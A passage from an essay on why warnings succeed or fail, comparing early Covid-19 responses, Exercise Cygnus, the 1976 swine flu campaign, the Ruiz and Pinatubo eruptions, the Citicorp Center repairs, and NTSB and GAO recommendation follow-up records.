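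Governments then lost far more time than WHO had. On 30 January the expert committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Most governments took no concerted action until March, when the virus was already spreading widely at home or hospitals were filling up. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It concluded that most governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and that "wait and see" had seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain.

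The Panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight, but its finding about February still holds up fairly well because the declaration, the committee's advice and the lockdown of a city of 11 million people were all public by the end of January. Its labels for countries call for more caution, because it chose the 28 countries it studied partly for having the best, middling and worst death rates, and then described the worst performers as having denied and delayed.

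WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March because it was alarmed by the spread of the disease and by how little governments were doing. The word had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations, yet many governments acted within days. By then hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, which may have persuaded them more than any WHO announcement.

### Four governments and the same reports

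The early reports were easy to find. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019), a bulletin from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, covered the Wuhan cases and said that Hong Kong and Taiwanese officials had already published details. ProMED's follow-up, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020), included a letter from Hong Kong's health authorities to doctors. By 7 January, Hong Kong had received 30 reports of patients who had recently been to Wuhan, according to ProMED.

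Lo Yi-chun, deputy head of Taiwan's disease control agency, read about the outbreak on an online forum in the early hours of 31 December. The agency wrote to WHO and began inspecting flights from Wuhan the same day. It sent two experts to the city in mid-January, before WHO's own visit. Taiwan soon had slightly better information than other governments because it had followed up on a report that they could also have read.

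South Korea moved almost as early. A week after the country's first case, officials asked companies to develop tests, and on 4 February the officials authorised one. A large outbreak began in the city of Daegu later that month, and laboratories could soon test more than 10,000 people a day.

The alert also reached relevant officials and experts in the UK. England's deputy chief medical officer passed on a ProMED update on 3 January, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that a report from Wuhan he saw around 8 January suggested to him that a pandemic was under way.

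The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions in November 2025. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 a lost month. Ministers knew by then that up to 80% of people could be infected in a bad scenario. The *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames poor testing, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. If the government had introduced its advisory measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown a week later might have been shorter or unnecessary.

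The Inquiry also cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. A week matters that much because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every three days, they increase about fivefold in a week. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. In February 2026 the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented the modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page.

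American officials also noticed the outbreak quickly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted doctors on 8 January, and the government imposed its travel ban early. Testing was the problem. The CDC sent laboratories a faulty kit in February, and for most of that month other laboratories could not use their own tests without federal permission.

By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK and roughly 350,000 in the US. All four counts missed some deaths, but far too few to explain the difference.

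### Why the responses differed

Memory of an earlier epidemic is the most common explanation. SARS hit Taiwan hard in 2003, and Taiwan then built the command centre that it used in 2020. MERS infected 185 people in South Korea in 2015, killed 38 and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism. The UK had one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths.

Canada and New Zealand don't fit this pattern. Toronto had a serious SARS outbreak, and a public inquiry there urged governments to take precautions without waiting for scientific certainty. Yet Canada's Covid-19 death rate in 2020 was more than twenty times South Korea's. New Zealand barely encountered SARS, but the Independent Panel classed it among the countries that aggressively contained Covid-19. Experience of an earlier outbreak probably helps most when a government responds by building laboratories, passing laws and hiring staff.

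After MERS, South Korea changed the law so that officials could authorise new tests quickly and use phone and payment records to trace contacts. In the US, an existing legal rule slowed the approval of new tests. The emergency declaration that let the government fast-track tests also required laboratories to get approval for tests they had developed themselves, and regulators relaxed this requirement only on 29 February.

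The UK had the legal powers it needed for most purposes. On 10 February, ministers used a 1984 public health law to let officials detain people who might be infected, and they used it again to enforce the lockdown. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the Inquiry that the law made health measures at the border confusing, because the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are responsible for health in their own nations. This may explain some of the trouble at airports, but not the slow growth of testing.

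The people who received the alert differed less than the steps between them and a decision. Lo worked for an agency that could send inspectors to an airport that day, whereas a British epidemiologist who thought a pandemic had begun could only persuade other advisers, who advised ministers.

Fear of overreacting also held governments back. BBC News, reporting on the Inquiry's findings, said that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. In the US, a senior CDC official told reporters on 25 February that the virus would spread in American communities and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell, the president was angry, and the next day he put the vice president in charge of the response. The president later told the journalist Bob Woodward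 that he had played the virus down to avoid panic.

Taiwan's first step carried little risk of embarrassment because it was so cheap. Suppose inspecting the flights cost $1 million and would cut the cost of a $100 billion pandemic by 1%. The expected savings would then exceed the cost if the chance of a pandemic was above one in 1,000. Closing schools on 31 December would have needed far stronger evidence. Governments that thought they had to choose between carrying on and shutting down the country had a good reason to wait, but they could also have taken small steps like Taiwan's.

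Officials in East Asia believed they could halt a virus with good testing, tracing and isolation. The UK's plans offered few of those options. The government's 2011 strategy was for influenza, and it aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks but included little on preventing them. UK officials who took the alert seriously therefore had a plan ready for hospitals and mortuaries but none for stopping the disease.

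Many other differences could explain the gap. Taiwan distrusted China's official statements and, as it was not a WHO member, had less reason to wait for WHO's advice. People in Taiwan and South Korea were used to wearing masks. South Korea's northern border is closed, so almost everyone arrives by air or sea, though that is nearly true of the UK as well. Travellers from Italy, Spain and France repeatedly brought the virus to the UK in late February and March, when testing still concentrated on people coming from Asia. With four governments and at least this many explanations, the comparison can rule out a few simple ones, such as the UK not having received the alert, but it cannot show how much each factor mattered.

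### Exercise Cygnus and the lessons left undone

Before the alerts of January 2020, Britain had already received more detailed warnings about its own preparedness. In February 2016, British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. They discussed South Korea's experience of quarantining about 17,000 people and listed 12 actions, which included writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign each action to somebody but never did, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). Nobody had finished the briefing paper or the comparison when Covid-19 arrived.

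Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000. The exercise report set out 22 lessons and concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, but the record of their meeting does not mention this conclusion. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was due to finish its work by early 2018.

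By August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning team was complaining that the health department had not committed enough resources. The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a no-deal exit from the European Union. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought the board would have missed its deadline even without that work. By June 2020, several months into the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

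Hancock told the Inquiry he was reassured that there was a structure to deal with Cygnus. By reassuring ministers, a board with a title and a work plan can do more harm than an unanswered letter, since a minister who gets no reply at least knows that something is missing. Hancock's own assurances later misled others. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry criticised the department's top official for failing to correct them.

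Acting on every lesson from the exercises would not have stopped Covid-19. Cygnus assumed that a flu virus had already spread, and no British exercise included mass testing or lockdowns. The lessons on hospital and care home capacity would still have been useful, and care homes came up repeatedly. The preparations for leaving the EU also helped. Ministers said this work had given the government 15,000 extra staff and the health service better stocks of medicines.

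Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations on pandemics in 16 reports, and governments had ignored most of their advice. But any checklist may be a poor measure of readiness. Experts' preparedness scores did not predict how countries did in 2020, and the US ranked first on one of the main indexes.

Secrecy made it easier to neglect the work. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported for a local government magazine that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard central government had not shared the lessons with local councils, although councils run much of social care. The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise, and within six months a plan naming who will do what. It also recommended that they report to their parliaments every three years on which recommendations they have accepted and what progress they have made. The UK government (2025)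 answered these proposals six months later. That is a start, but ministers had also answered Cygnus, by setting up the board. The three-yearly reports matter more than an answer because they would show members of parliament when a deadline had passed.

### What it costs to act on an alarm

In early 1976 a swine flu virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Scientists thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. David Sencer, the head of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole American population. President Gerald Ford agreed in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

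The virus never spread beyond the base. The government had vaccinated more than 40 million people by December, when it suspended the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all, and Sencer lost his job.

Ford's decision was more reasonable than this outcome makes it look. Pandemics in 1957 and 1968 had spread before manufacturers could make enough vaccine, and waiting for proof might have led to another shortage. His mistake was to treat making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. Making it early was an inexpensive precaution, but injecting it exposed healthy people to a small risk that nobody could undo. Some scientists came to favour storing the flu vaccine until the disease reappeared, including Albert Sabin,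 who had developed the oral polio vaccine.

In 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1, another swine flu. WHO defined a pandemic by how far a new virus had spread, not by how many people it killed, and this one proved mild for most people. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect with the declaration. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. It also complained that WHO had kept secret the names of advisers who might have links to drug companies. An official review published in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had driven WHO's decisions.

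The 2009 alarm was about a real pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and later estimates for the first year run from about 150,000 to 575,000. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the pandemic lulled British governments into "a false sense of security". Criticism of the alarm may also have made WHO more cautious in January 2020, although the Regulations' slow procedures and an evenly divided committee would be enough to explain the delay.

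Near misses can mislead people in the same way. In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Jeremy Farrar, who ran the medical charity Wellcome in 2020, recalled that bird flu had killed about 60% of the roughly 100 people who caught it in Vietnam, then fizzled out. Farrar took this as a warning of something worse. A health minister who had heard briefings on SARS, bird flu, MERS and Ebola might as easily have concluded that such outbreaks usually fizzle out.

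### The seven questions

| Question | WHO's emergency declaration, 2020 | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, every government | Yes, ministers, but the record of their meeting omits the main conclusion | Yes, the president |
| Did it name an action and a date? | Actions, but no date | 22 lessons; officials later set a deadline | Yes, vaccinate everyone before winter |
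| Who would bear the cost of acting? | Governments, businesses and travellers | A health department short of staff and money | Taxpayers, and people harmed by the vaccine |
| Who had to prove their case? | In most countries, people who wanted restrictions | People who wanted resources for preparation | People who wanted to wait |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | No | Only to others inside government | In practice yes, because vaccine makers needed a decision |
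| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | Only by appealing to the public, as WHO did on 11 March | No, and the report was not public | No need |
| Had earlier alarms proved false? | SARS, bird flu and H1N1 had done less harm than experts had feared | H1N1 had been mild | No, the last two pandemics had been real |

People acted on the warning from Fort Dix, which did best on these questions, but the predicted pandemic did not happen. A warning's route can explain why somebody acted on it, but not whether they should have. WHO's declaration was right, reached everyone who could act and carried sensible advice, but most governments treated it as news about China.

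### A louder alarm

WHO's member states tried to fix some of these weaknesses when they amended the Regulations in June 2024. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely within several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require fast, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

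The new "pandemic emergency" level gives a legal meaning to "pandemic", the word that seemed to move governments in March 2020. Its definition includes the phrase "high risk", which lets the director-general declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. Under this definition, WHO could have argued for one on 30 January 2020, when Wuhan was locked down and 18 other countries had cases, six weeks before it called the outbreak a pandemic.

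It would not have helped in the three weeks before that. A pandemic emergency is a type of international emergency, so WHO can't declare one any sooner, and the expert committee that split on 23 January would have had to consider a harder question. Governments may also treat an ordinary international emergency as a sign that they can relax. An illness like MERS, which killed about a fifth of its patients in South Korea but spread mainly in hospitals, might never qualify as a pandemic emergency.

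The new level of alarm doesn't require governments to respond by a deadline or explain why they have done nothing. Each country must now name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, which at least gives WHO someone to follow up with. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, former co-chairs of The Independent Panel, wrote in its *No time to gamble* (2024) that at the current rate of change Covid-19 would not be the last pandemic of such devastation. The US rejected the amendments in July 2025, so the new level has no legal force for one of the four governments that responded at different speeds in 2020.

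## Warnings that were acted on: two volcanoes and a skyscraper

On 7 October 1985, government geologists in Colombia finished a map that showed mud burying the town of Armero if the volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted. It erupted on 13 November, mud buried Armero, and about 23,000 people died. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. Scientists there had also drawn their map only weeks before, but more than 60,000 people got away in time and the eruption killed a few hundred. The comparison is imperfect because the two volcanoes behaved differently and the Pinatubo team had learned from Armero. We can still learn more from it about what makes a warning work than we could from another failure.

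### The map of Armero

Ice covers the summit of Ruiz. An eruption can melt it, and the water picks up soil and rock as it runs down the valleys, forming a mudflow called a lahar. The US National Research Council, which sent a team to Colombia, says in the *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* section of its report that a lahar in 1845 killed 1,000 people and crossed the land where Armero later stood. The volcano was then so quiet that a 1985 civil defence booklet on about a dozen hazards left volcanoes out.

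Climbers began to feel earthquakes in December 1984. In March the UN sent the volcanologist John Tomblin, who recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. The first four seismographs reached the mountain in July. INGEOMINAS, the national geology institute, produced the map, and its report put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100% if the volcano erupted.

Many officials took this seriously. Civil defence volunteers counted the people living along the rivers and visited towns to talk about the danger, though they knew little about lahars. But members of Congress complained that civil defence and the geologists might scare the public. The National Research Council's team found no evidence that they had done so. The regional emergency committee planned to meet on 15 November to work on its response, including how local officials would pass a warning on to residents.

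The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the night of the 13th, two days before that meeting. Ash began falling on Armero at about 5 p.m. The committee happened to be in session and used the map to pick out the towns that should prepare to leave, including Armero. At about 7:30 the regional Red Cross reportedly radioed an evacuation order to its Armero office, but nobody seems to have organised an evacuation. In a documentary described in Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, one survivor remembers a fire engine touring the town at 6 p.m. with the message to stay at home.

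The main eruption began just after nine. A storm had cut the electricity, and the regional head of civil defence could not reach Armero by radio. The mud arrived after eleven. Local officials may have had up to an hour and three quarters to sound an alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in under half an hour. The mayor had apparently thought the mud would move slowly.

Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concluded that the government acted responsibly on the whole but would not bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm, which made the catastrophe, in his words, "a calculated risk". An early evacuation would certainly have been expensive. If the town's 30,000 people had left on 11 September, when a small eruption first got the government's attention, they would have spent nine weeks away from home without knowing when they could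 return.

Instead of a nine-week evacuation, Armero needed people watching the river, a siren that worked without mains electricity, and a prior agreement that the siren meant "walk uphill now". A false alarm would then have meant a lost night's sleep. The geologist Darrell Herd told the Los Angeles Times, in *But They Didn't Know When Volcano Would Erupt*, that finished plans might not have prevented the disaster, because the slopes were so steep and held so much ice. That seems too pessimistic for Armero, given how long the mud took to arrive.

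### Five levels at Pinatubo

Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people nearby did not believe it was a volcano. In August 1990 Aetas, the mountain's indigenous people, went with a Catholic nun to report rumbling and cracked ground to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS). The institute blamed a recent large earthquake and heavy rain, and told the provincial governor that the volcano was not involved. The nun returned in April 1991 after a series of steam explosions. This time PHIVOLCS recommended that everyone within 10 km of the summit leave, although it could not say whether an eruption was coming.

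A small team from the US Geological Survey joined them later that month. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues recount in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that the scientists did not think they could promise a prediction, because nobody had ever recorded what Pinatubo did before an eruption. On 13 May they instead published a scale of unrest, with criteria for each level, so that civil defence officials and military commanders could plan for each one.

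| Level | Meaning | Declared | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Magma probably involved; could eventually erupt | 13 May | About 5,000 people had already left the 10 km zone |
| 3 | Eruption possible within two weeks | 5 June | About 10,000 Aetas moved to camps |
| 4 | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June | One province ordered evacuation to 20 km on its side |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | 9 June | PHIVOLCS recommended 20 km on all sides; 14,500 Americans left Clark Air Base the next day |

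The alert scale separated deciding what to do at each level from deciding whether that level had been reached, which made both decisions easier. In May a sceptical governor could discuss what to do at Level 4 without believing that it would ever come. In June only one person, the PHIVOLCS director Raymundo Punongbayan, had to decide whether it had come. Mayors and governors still had to order evacuations in three provinces, two of which had disputed governorships. Because volcanoes often go quiet shortly before they erupt, the scale also required scientists to wait a week after activity fell before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3.

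Reporters misread "possible within 2 weeks" as a forecast, and one commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate. When a day passed without an explosion, the press complained that the prediction was wrong. Punongbayan then declared Level 5 because observers mistakenly thought they had seen a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot ash and gas. The declaration still persuaded more people to leave before the first large explosions on 12 June.

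The hazard map was no more persuasive by itself than Colombia's had been. The scientists gave one province's officials a photocopied sketch with question marks on it, and few people noticed when a newspaper printed the map. Most officials did not understand terms such as "pyroclastic flow". The scientists therefore showed a video of real eruptions and their victims to everyone from President Corazon Aquino to villagers, and left about 50 copies behind. Viewers usually reacted at first with shock or disbelief, but some sceptics changed their minds. PHIVOLCS used plain circles for evacuation zones, which an official could draw with a pencil and string.

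People also distrusted the scientists, suspecting them of ignorance, land-grabbing and working for the American military. But PHIVOLCS had held a seat on the national disaster council since 1990 and knew the civil defence office well, while Colombia had almost no experience of volcanic emergencies.

### A narrow escape

Newhall (2021), in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, lists ways the effort at Pinatubo could have failed. The US aid agency at first opposed sending the American team, and it took two weeks and the ambassador's help to change its mind. In mid-May a foreign expert who had seen only the early earthquake data advised by fax that the tremors were "not very dangerous". The team ignored the advice because by then it was also measuring sulphur dioxide, a gas that rising magma gives off. Officials were still moving people out on 14 June and on 15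 June, the day of the main eruption. More Aetas would have died without the smaller explosions of 12 June, which took place in clear weather and convinced most of the remaining sceptics.

Punongbayan and colleagues estimated that more than 20,000 of those who left would certainly have died if they had stayed. The warnings probably saved somewhat fewer, since the explosions of 12 June would have frightened some people into leaving anyway. The scientists had treated ash as a nuisance rather than a danger, but a typhoon soaked it during the eruption, and most of the dead were under roofs that collapsed beneath the wet ash. The first count was 200 to 300 deaths, and Newhall now gives about 400.

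Pinatubo was easier to forecast than Ruiz. It threw out a few hundred times as much material, but its unrest rose steadily and visibly for about ten days in June. Geologists who climbed Ruiz the day before it erupted saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion, and the eruption came at night in a storm. Armero was easier to evacuate, though, because its people had time to walk to safety after the eruption started, whereas people near Pinatubo could not have outrun its pyroclastic flows.

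Colombia's later experience is in some ways a better comparison with Armero than Pinatubo is, because the volcano and the country were the same. In 1989, with new monitoring stations in place, Colombia's geological service warned that Ruiz was about to erupt again and that people should evacuate. Officials who remembered Armero needed far less persuading this time, and Eos reports that nobody died.

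### Guadeloupe, where the volcano stopped

Newhall thinks Pinatubo's magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May. Something like that may have happened in 1976 at La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year when the volcano blew out steam and old rock on 8 July, and 25,000 people left of their own accord. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff announced there was no risk. Other scientists thought magma was rising, and in August an analysis of the ash seemed to find fresh volcanic glass, which would have meant new magma was near the surface.

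The authorities evacuated about 73,000 people between 12 and 15 August (Beauducel and Besson, 2008, *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*). John Tomblin, whom the UN later sent to Ruiz, was one of the authorities' two main scientific advisers. The glass turned out not to be fresh. No magma emerged and nobody died, but people stayed away for four to six months. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost at 60% of annual "per capita" GDP, which probably means 60% of the island's yearly output.

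In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) examined what officials should have believed at the time. They had experts estimate how likely each observation would be if magma were rising and if it were not, then combined the answers with the 1976 data. For the end of August, this gave about a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. The experts knew that no magmatic eruption had followed, which may have lowered the 40% figure. Even at 40%, an effective precaution is justified if it does less than two-fifths of the harm it would prevent in an eruption, and an eruption could have killed tens of thousands of people. The evacuation was justified, but an official who evacuates at those odds will seem to have been wrong six times in ten.

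Many islanders still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and Beauducel and Besson list winning back public confidence among the observatory's priorities. The volcano has been restless again since 1992, and anyone who orders another evacuation will face people who remember the last one. There is less evidence that the Guadeloupe evacuation made officials elsewhere more cautious. Colombia's government feared a false alarm and the Pinatubo scientists feared losing their credibility, but local circumstances were enough to explain both fears.

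### The Citicorp Center

William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center in New York, found a weakness in his own building. The 59-storey tower, finished in 1977, stands on four tall columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners, to leave room for a church. In 1978, after a student's question, LeMessurier checked how the frame would cope with winds hitting the tower's corners, although the building code required him to check only winds hitting a side. This account comes from Joe Morgenstern's 1995 article in The New Yorker, which relied largely on LeMessurier's own account.

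He calculated that diagonal winds raised the forces in some braces by 40%. He had also learned that the builders had bolted joints he had specified as welded. The force in those bolts rose by 160%, because they had to hold only the difference between the pull of the wind and the weight of the building pressing down. For example, if the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses back with 75, the bolts hold 25. When the pull rises to 140, they must hold 65, which is 160% more.

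LeMessurier estimated that a storm expected about once in 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the machine that damped its swaying. He went to the bank's senior executives, who agreed within days to repairs. For about two months, welders attached steel plates over more than 200 joints at night, while office staff used the building by day. City officials knew and prepared an evacuation plan, but the public heard only that the bank was strengthening the tower. A newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet. In September, a hurricane that might have reached New York veered out to sea.

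LeMessurier had the credibility to give this warning because nobody could claim to understand the structure better. He also had a motive, since a collapse would have ruined him, and he brought a remedy that the bank could afford. The engineers who objected to launching Challenger also knew their hardware, but the only remedy they could offer that night was a delay, which their employer's customer did not want.

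Later writers have questioned the heroic version. The architect Eugene Kremer criticised the secrecy, which left thousands of neighbours unable to decide for themselves whether to stay. Diane Hartley, then a Princeton student, is often credited with prompting the check, but she said she never spoke to LeMessurier and that a member of his staff had reassured her. If so, the concern led to repairs only when the designer himself raised it. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since recalculated the wind loads and concluded that diagonal winds were less dangerous than LeMessurier thought. He may therefore have raised a false alarm, although the repairs were reasonable given the figures he had.

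### The seven questions

| Question | Ruiz | Pinatubo | Guadeloupe | Citicorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, but Armero's officials did not grasp it | Yes, governors, mayors and base commanders | Yes, the island's authorities | Yes, the bank's executives |
| Did it name an action and a date? | Evacuation, but no agreed signal to start | Evacuation zones and alert levels with time windows | Yes, evacuate at once | Yes, weld the joints before a big storm |
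| Who would bear the cost of acting? | Residents and the government | Evacuees, the government and the US military | Evacuees and the island's economy | The bank and the engineer's insurers |
| Who had to prove their case? | People who wanted to evacuate | People who wanted to evacuate | In August, people who thought it safe to stay | Hardly anyone disputed it |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | No | Not formally, but each level called for a plan | Not formally, but the French president had demanded no deaths | No, but a known defect exposed the bank to lawsuits |
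| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | Yes, to Congress, which criticised them | Yes, to the president and to US commanders in Hawaii | No need | Yes, to the city |
| Had earlier alarms proved false? | No, but the September eruption had hurt nobody | No, but PHIVOLCS had wrongly reassured people in 1990 | Steam eruptions since 1690 had led to nothing worse | No |

Ruiz and Pinatubo differ most clearly on the second question. At Pinatubo, officials had been told beforehand what each alert level meant and had begun to plan for it. On the night Armero was destroyed, messages came by radio and telephone from several towns and agencies, and nobody had settled which of them was the signal to evacuate. This supports agreeing on the signal in advance, but it doesn't prove that the alert levels saved people at Pinatubo, because the scientists there also had American instruments and helicopters,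 and sceptics saw an entire air base evacuate.

The cases are also not independent. The Armero disaster prompted Maurice Krafft to make the video shown at Pinatubo, and the US government to strengthen the programme that sent the American team there. The alert levels drew on a scheme that Tomblin had suggested for a volcano in Papua New Guinea. Some of the apparently better decision-making in the Philippines therefore came from lessons learned in Colombia six years earlier.

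The same scale worked less well the next time. In July 1992 lava began to build a dome inside Pinatubo's crater. This was technically an eruption, so PHIVOLCS declared Level 5 and kept it there for almost five months. People living nearby could see nothing happening, and Punongbayan and colleagues believe the long alert somewhat reduced the trust PHIVOLCS had earned in 1991. That December PHIVOLCS rewrote the scale, reserving Level 5 for large explosive eruptions.

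## What the records of standing safety bodies show

The cases so far are well known because of how they ended. Some permanent safety bodies log every recommendation they make and the reply, so their records also include thousands of forgotten ones. These recommendations should be easier to heed than Roger Boisjoly's memo about the shuttle's seals, because they usually follow an accident or audit. By then, people have often already died or money has been lost, and investigators have had months to work out a remedy.

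### Ninety days to answer

The NTSB investigates rail, road, ship and pipeline accidents as well as air crashes, but it cannot regulate or punish anybody. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it rejects. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply. For recommendations about airlines, the department must also report to Congress every year and explain any deadline it has missed.

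According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the board has made 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and has closed 82% of them as "acceptable", meaning it was satisfied with what the recipient did. Another 1,143, or about 7%, were still open on 30 September 2025. The board closed the remaining 11% or so in some other way, for instance after a refusal.

NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 12 closed as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. That rate leaves out most current refusals, because a refusal counts only when the NTSB gives up and closes the recommendation. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with replies the NTSB rated unacceptable, including 62 to the highway safety agency and 60 to the FAA. The NTSB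 had closed seven recommendations to the same agencies as unacceptable during the year. Keeping the others open makes sense, since the NTSB can go on pressing the agencies to act.

Analyses from outside the NTSB are less favorable. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an investigation by journalists at Indiana University and InvestigateTV, found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. These analyses each cover a single regulator, while the 82% also includes companies, states and trade associations, so the figures can all be correct.

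The 90-day rule also covered fewer than half of the NTSB's recommendations in fiscal 2025. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 138 recommendations for that year, 56 of them to the federal government. An airline or pipeline company can leave a recommendation unanswered without breaking this law.

### Seven refusals

Since 2024 the NTSB has had to tell Congress why it closed a recommendation to these agencies as unacceptable, and to include the recipient's side. The seven entries for 2025 suggest that the rating depends a lot on who assigns it.

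In 2018 a sightseeing helicopter came down in New York's East River and five passengers drowned. The NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial photography" in its regulations, because operators could sell sightseeing trips as photography flights, which face lighter rules. The FAA preferred to keep its flexible interpretation of the term and thought a revised staff manual had dealt with the problem. After a fatal landing accident in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of the risks at airlines going through a bankruptcy or merger. The FAA replied that it had told all its staff about the accident in a daily broadcast. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast came before the recommendation and did not mention those risks.

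Since 2012, the Coast Guard had been considering a third NTSB request, to test its civilian staff after accidents to the standard that applied to commercial crews. It introduced drug tests but no alcohol tests, and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as fulfilled.

In six of the seven failures listed for 2025, the recipient believed it had already done enough, so a list based on the recipients' own assessments would have included only one.

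The collision over Washington on 29 January 2025 killed 67 people. In March the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off a route near the airport when aircraft were using certain runways, and the Secretary of Transportation acted at once. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in its final report in January 2026. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that many of the serious gaps were no closer to being fixed, although she credited Congress with progress on a bill (NTSB). One official could close a helicopter route in a day, but many of the later changes needed new equipment, new rules or an act of Congress.

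### Counting what agencies have done

The GAO's 1994 warning about derivatives went largely unheeded, but its record across all its work is better. A federal agency has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about a GAO recommendation, and the GAO then checks for itself. In fiscal 2025 it found that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it had made five years earlier, against a target of 80% (GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*).

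The GAO used to measure the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years. That share fell from 77% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The GAO then began counting after five years, which brought the rate back to its earlier level. It explained that problems increasingly involve several agencies and take longer to fix, which is plausible. But nobody can tell from the new figure whether agencies got better at responding.

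A fixed cut-off also counts slow successes as failures. In 2016 the GAO reported that people with federal student loans, especially in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching call centres, and it recommended minimum opening hours. The Education Department set them in October 2024. The recommendation counts as a failure in the GAO's four-year rate, but the GAO listed the change among the benefits of its work in fiscal 2025.

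The definition of success can also change a rate by several points. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" 77% of 2,148 recommendations on duplication and cost savings. Counting only the fully addressed ones gives 72%. Rates also differ between agencies. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, gives a rate of 86% for the Department of Homeland Security. The department still had 39 open priority recommendations, which GAO thinks its head should deal with personally, both in May 2025 and after a later July review. It had implemented five, while GAO had dropped two as out of date and added seven.

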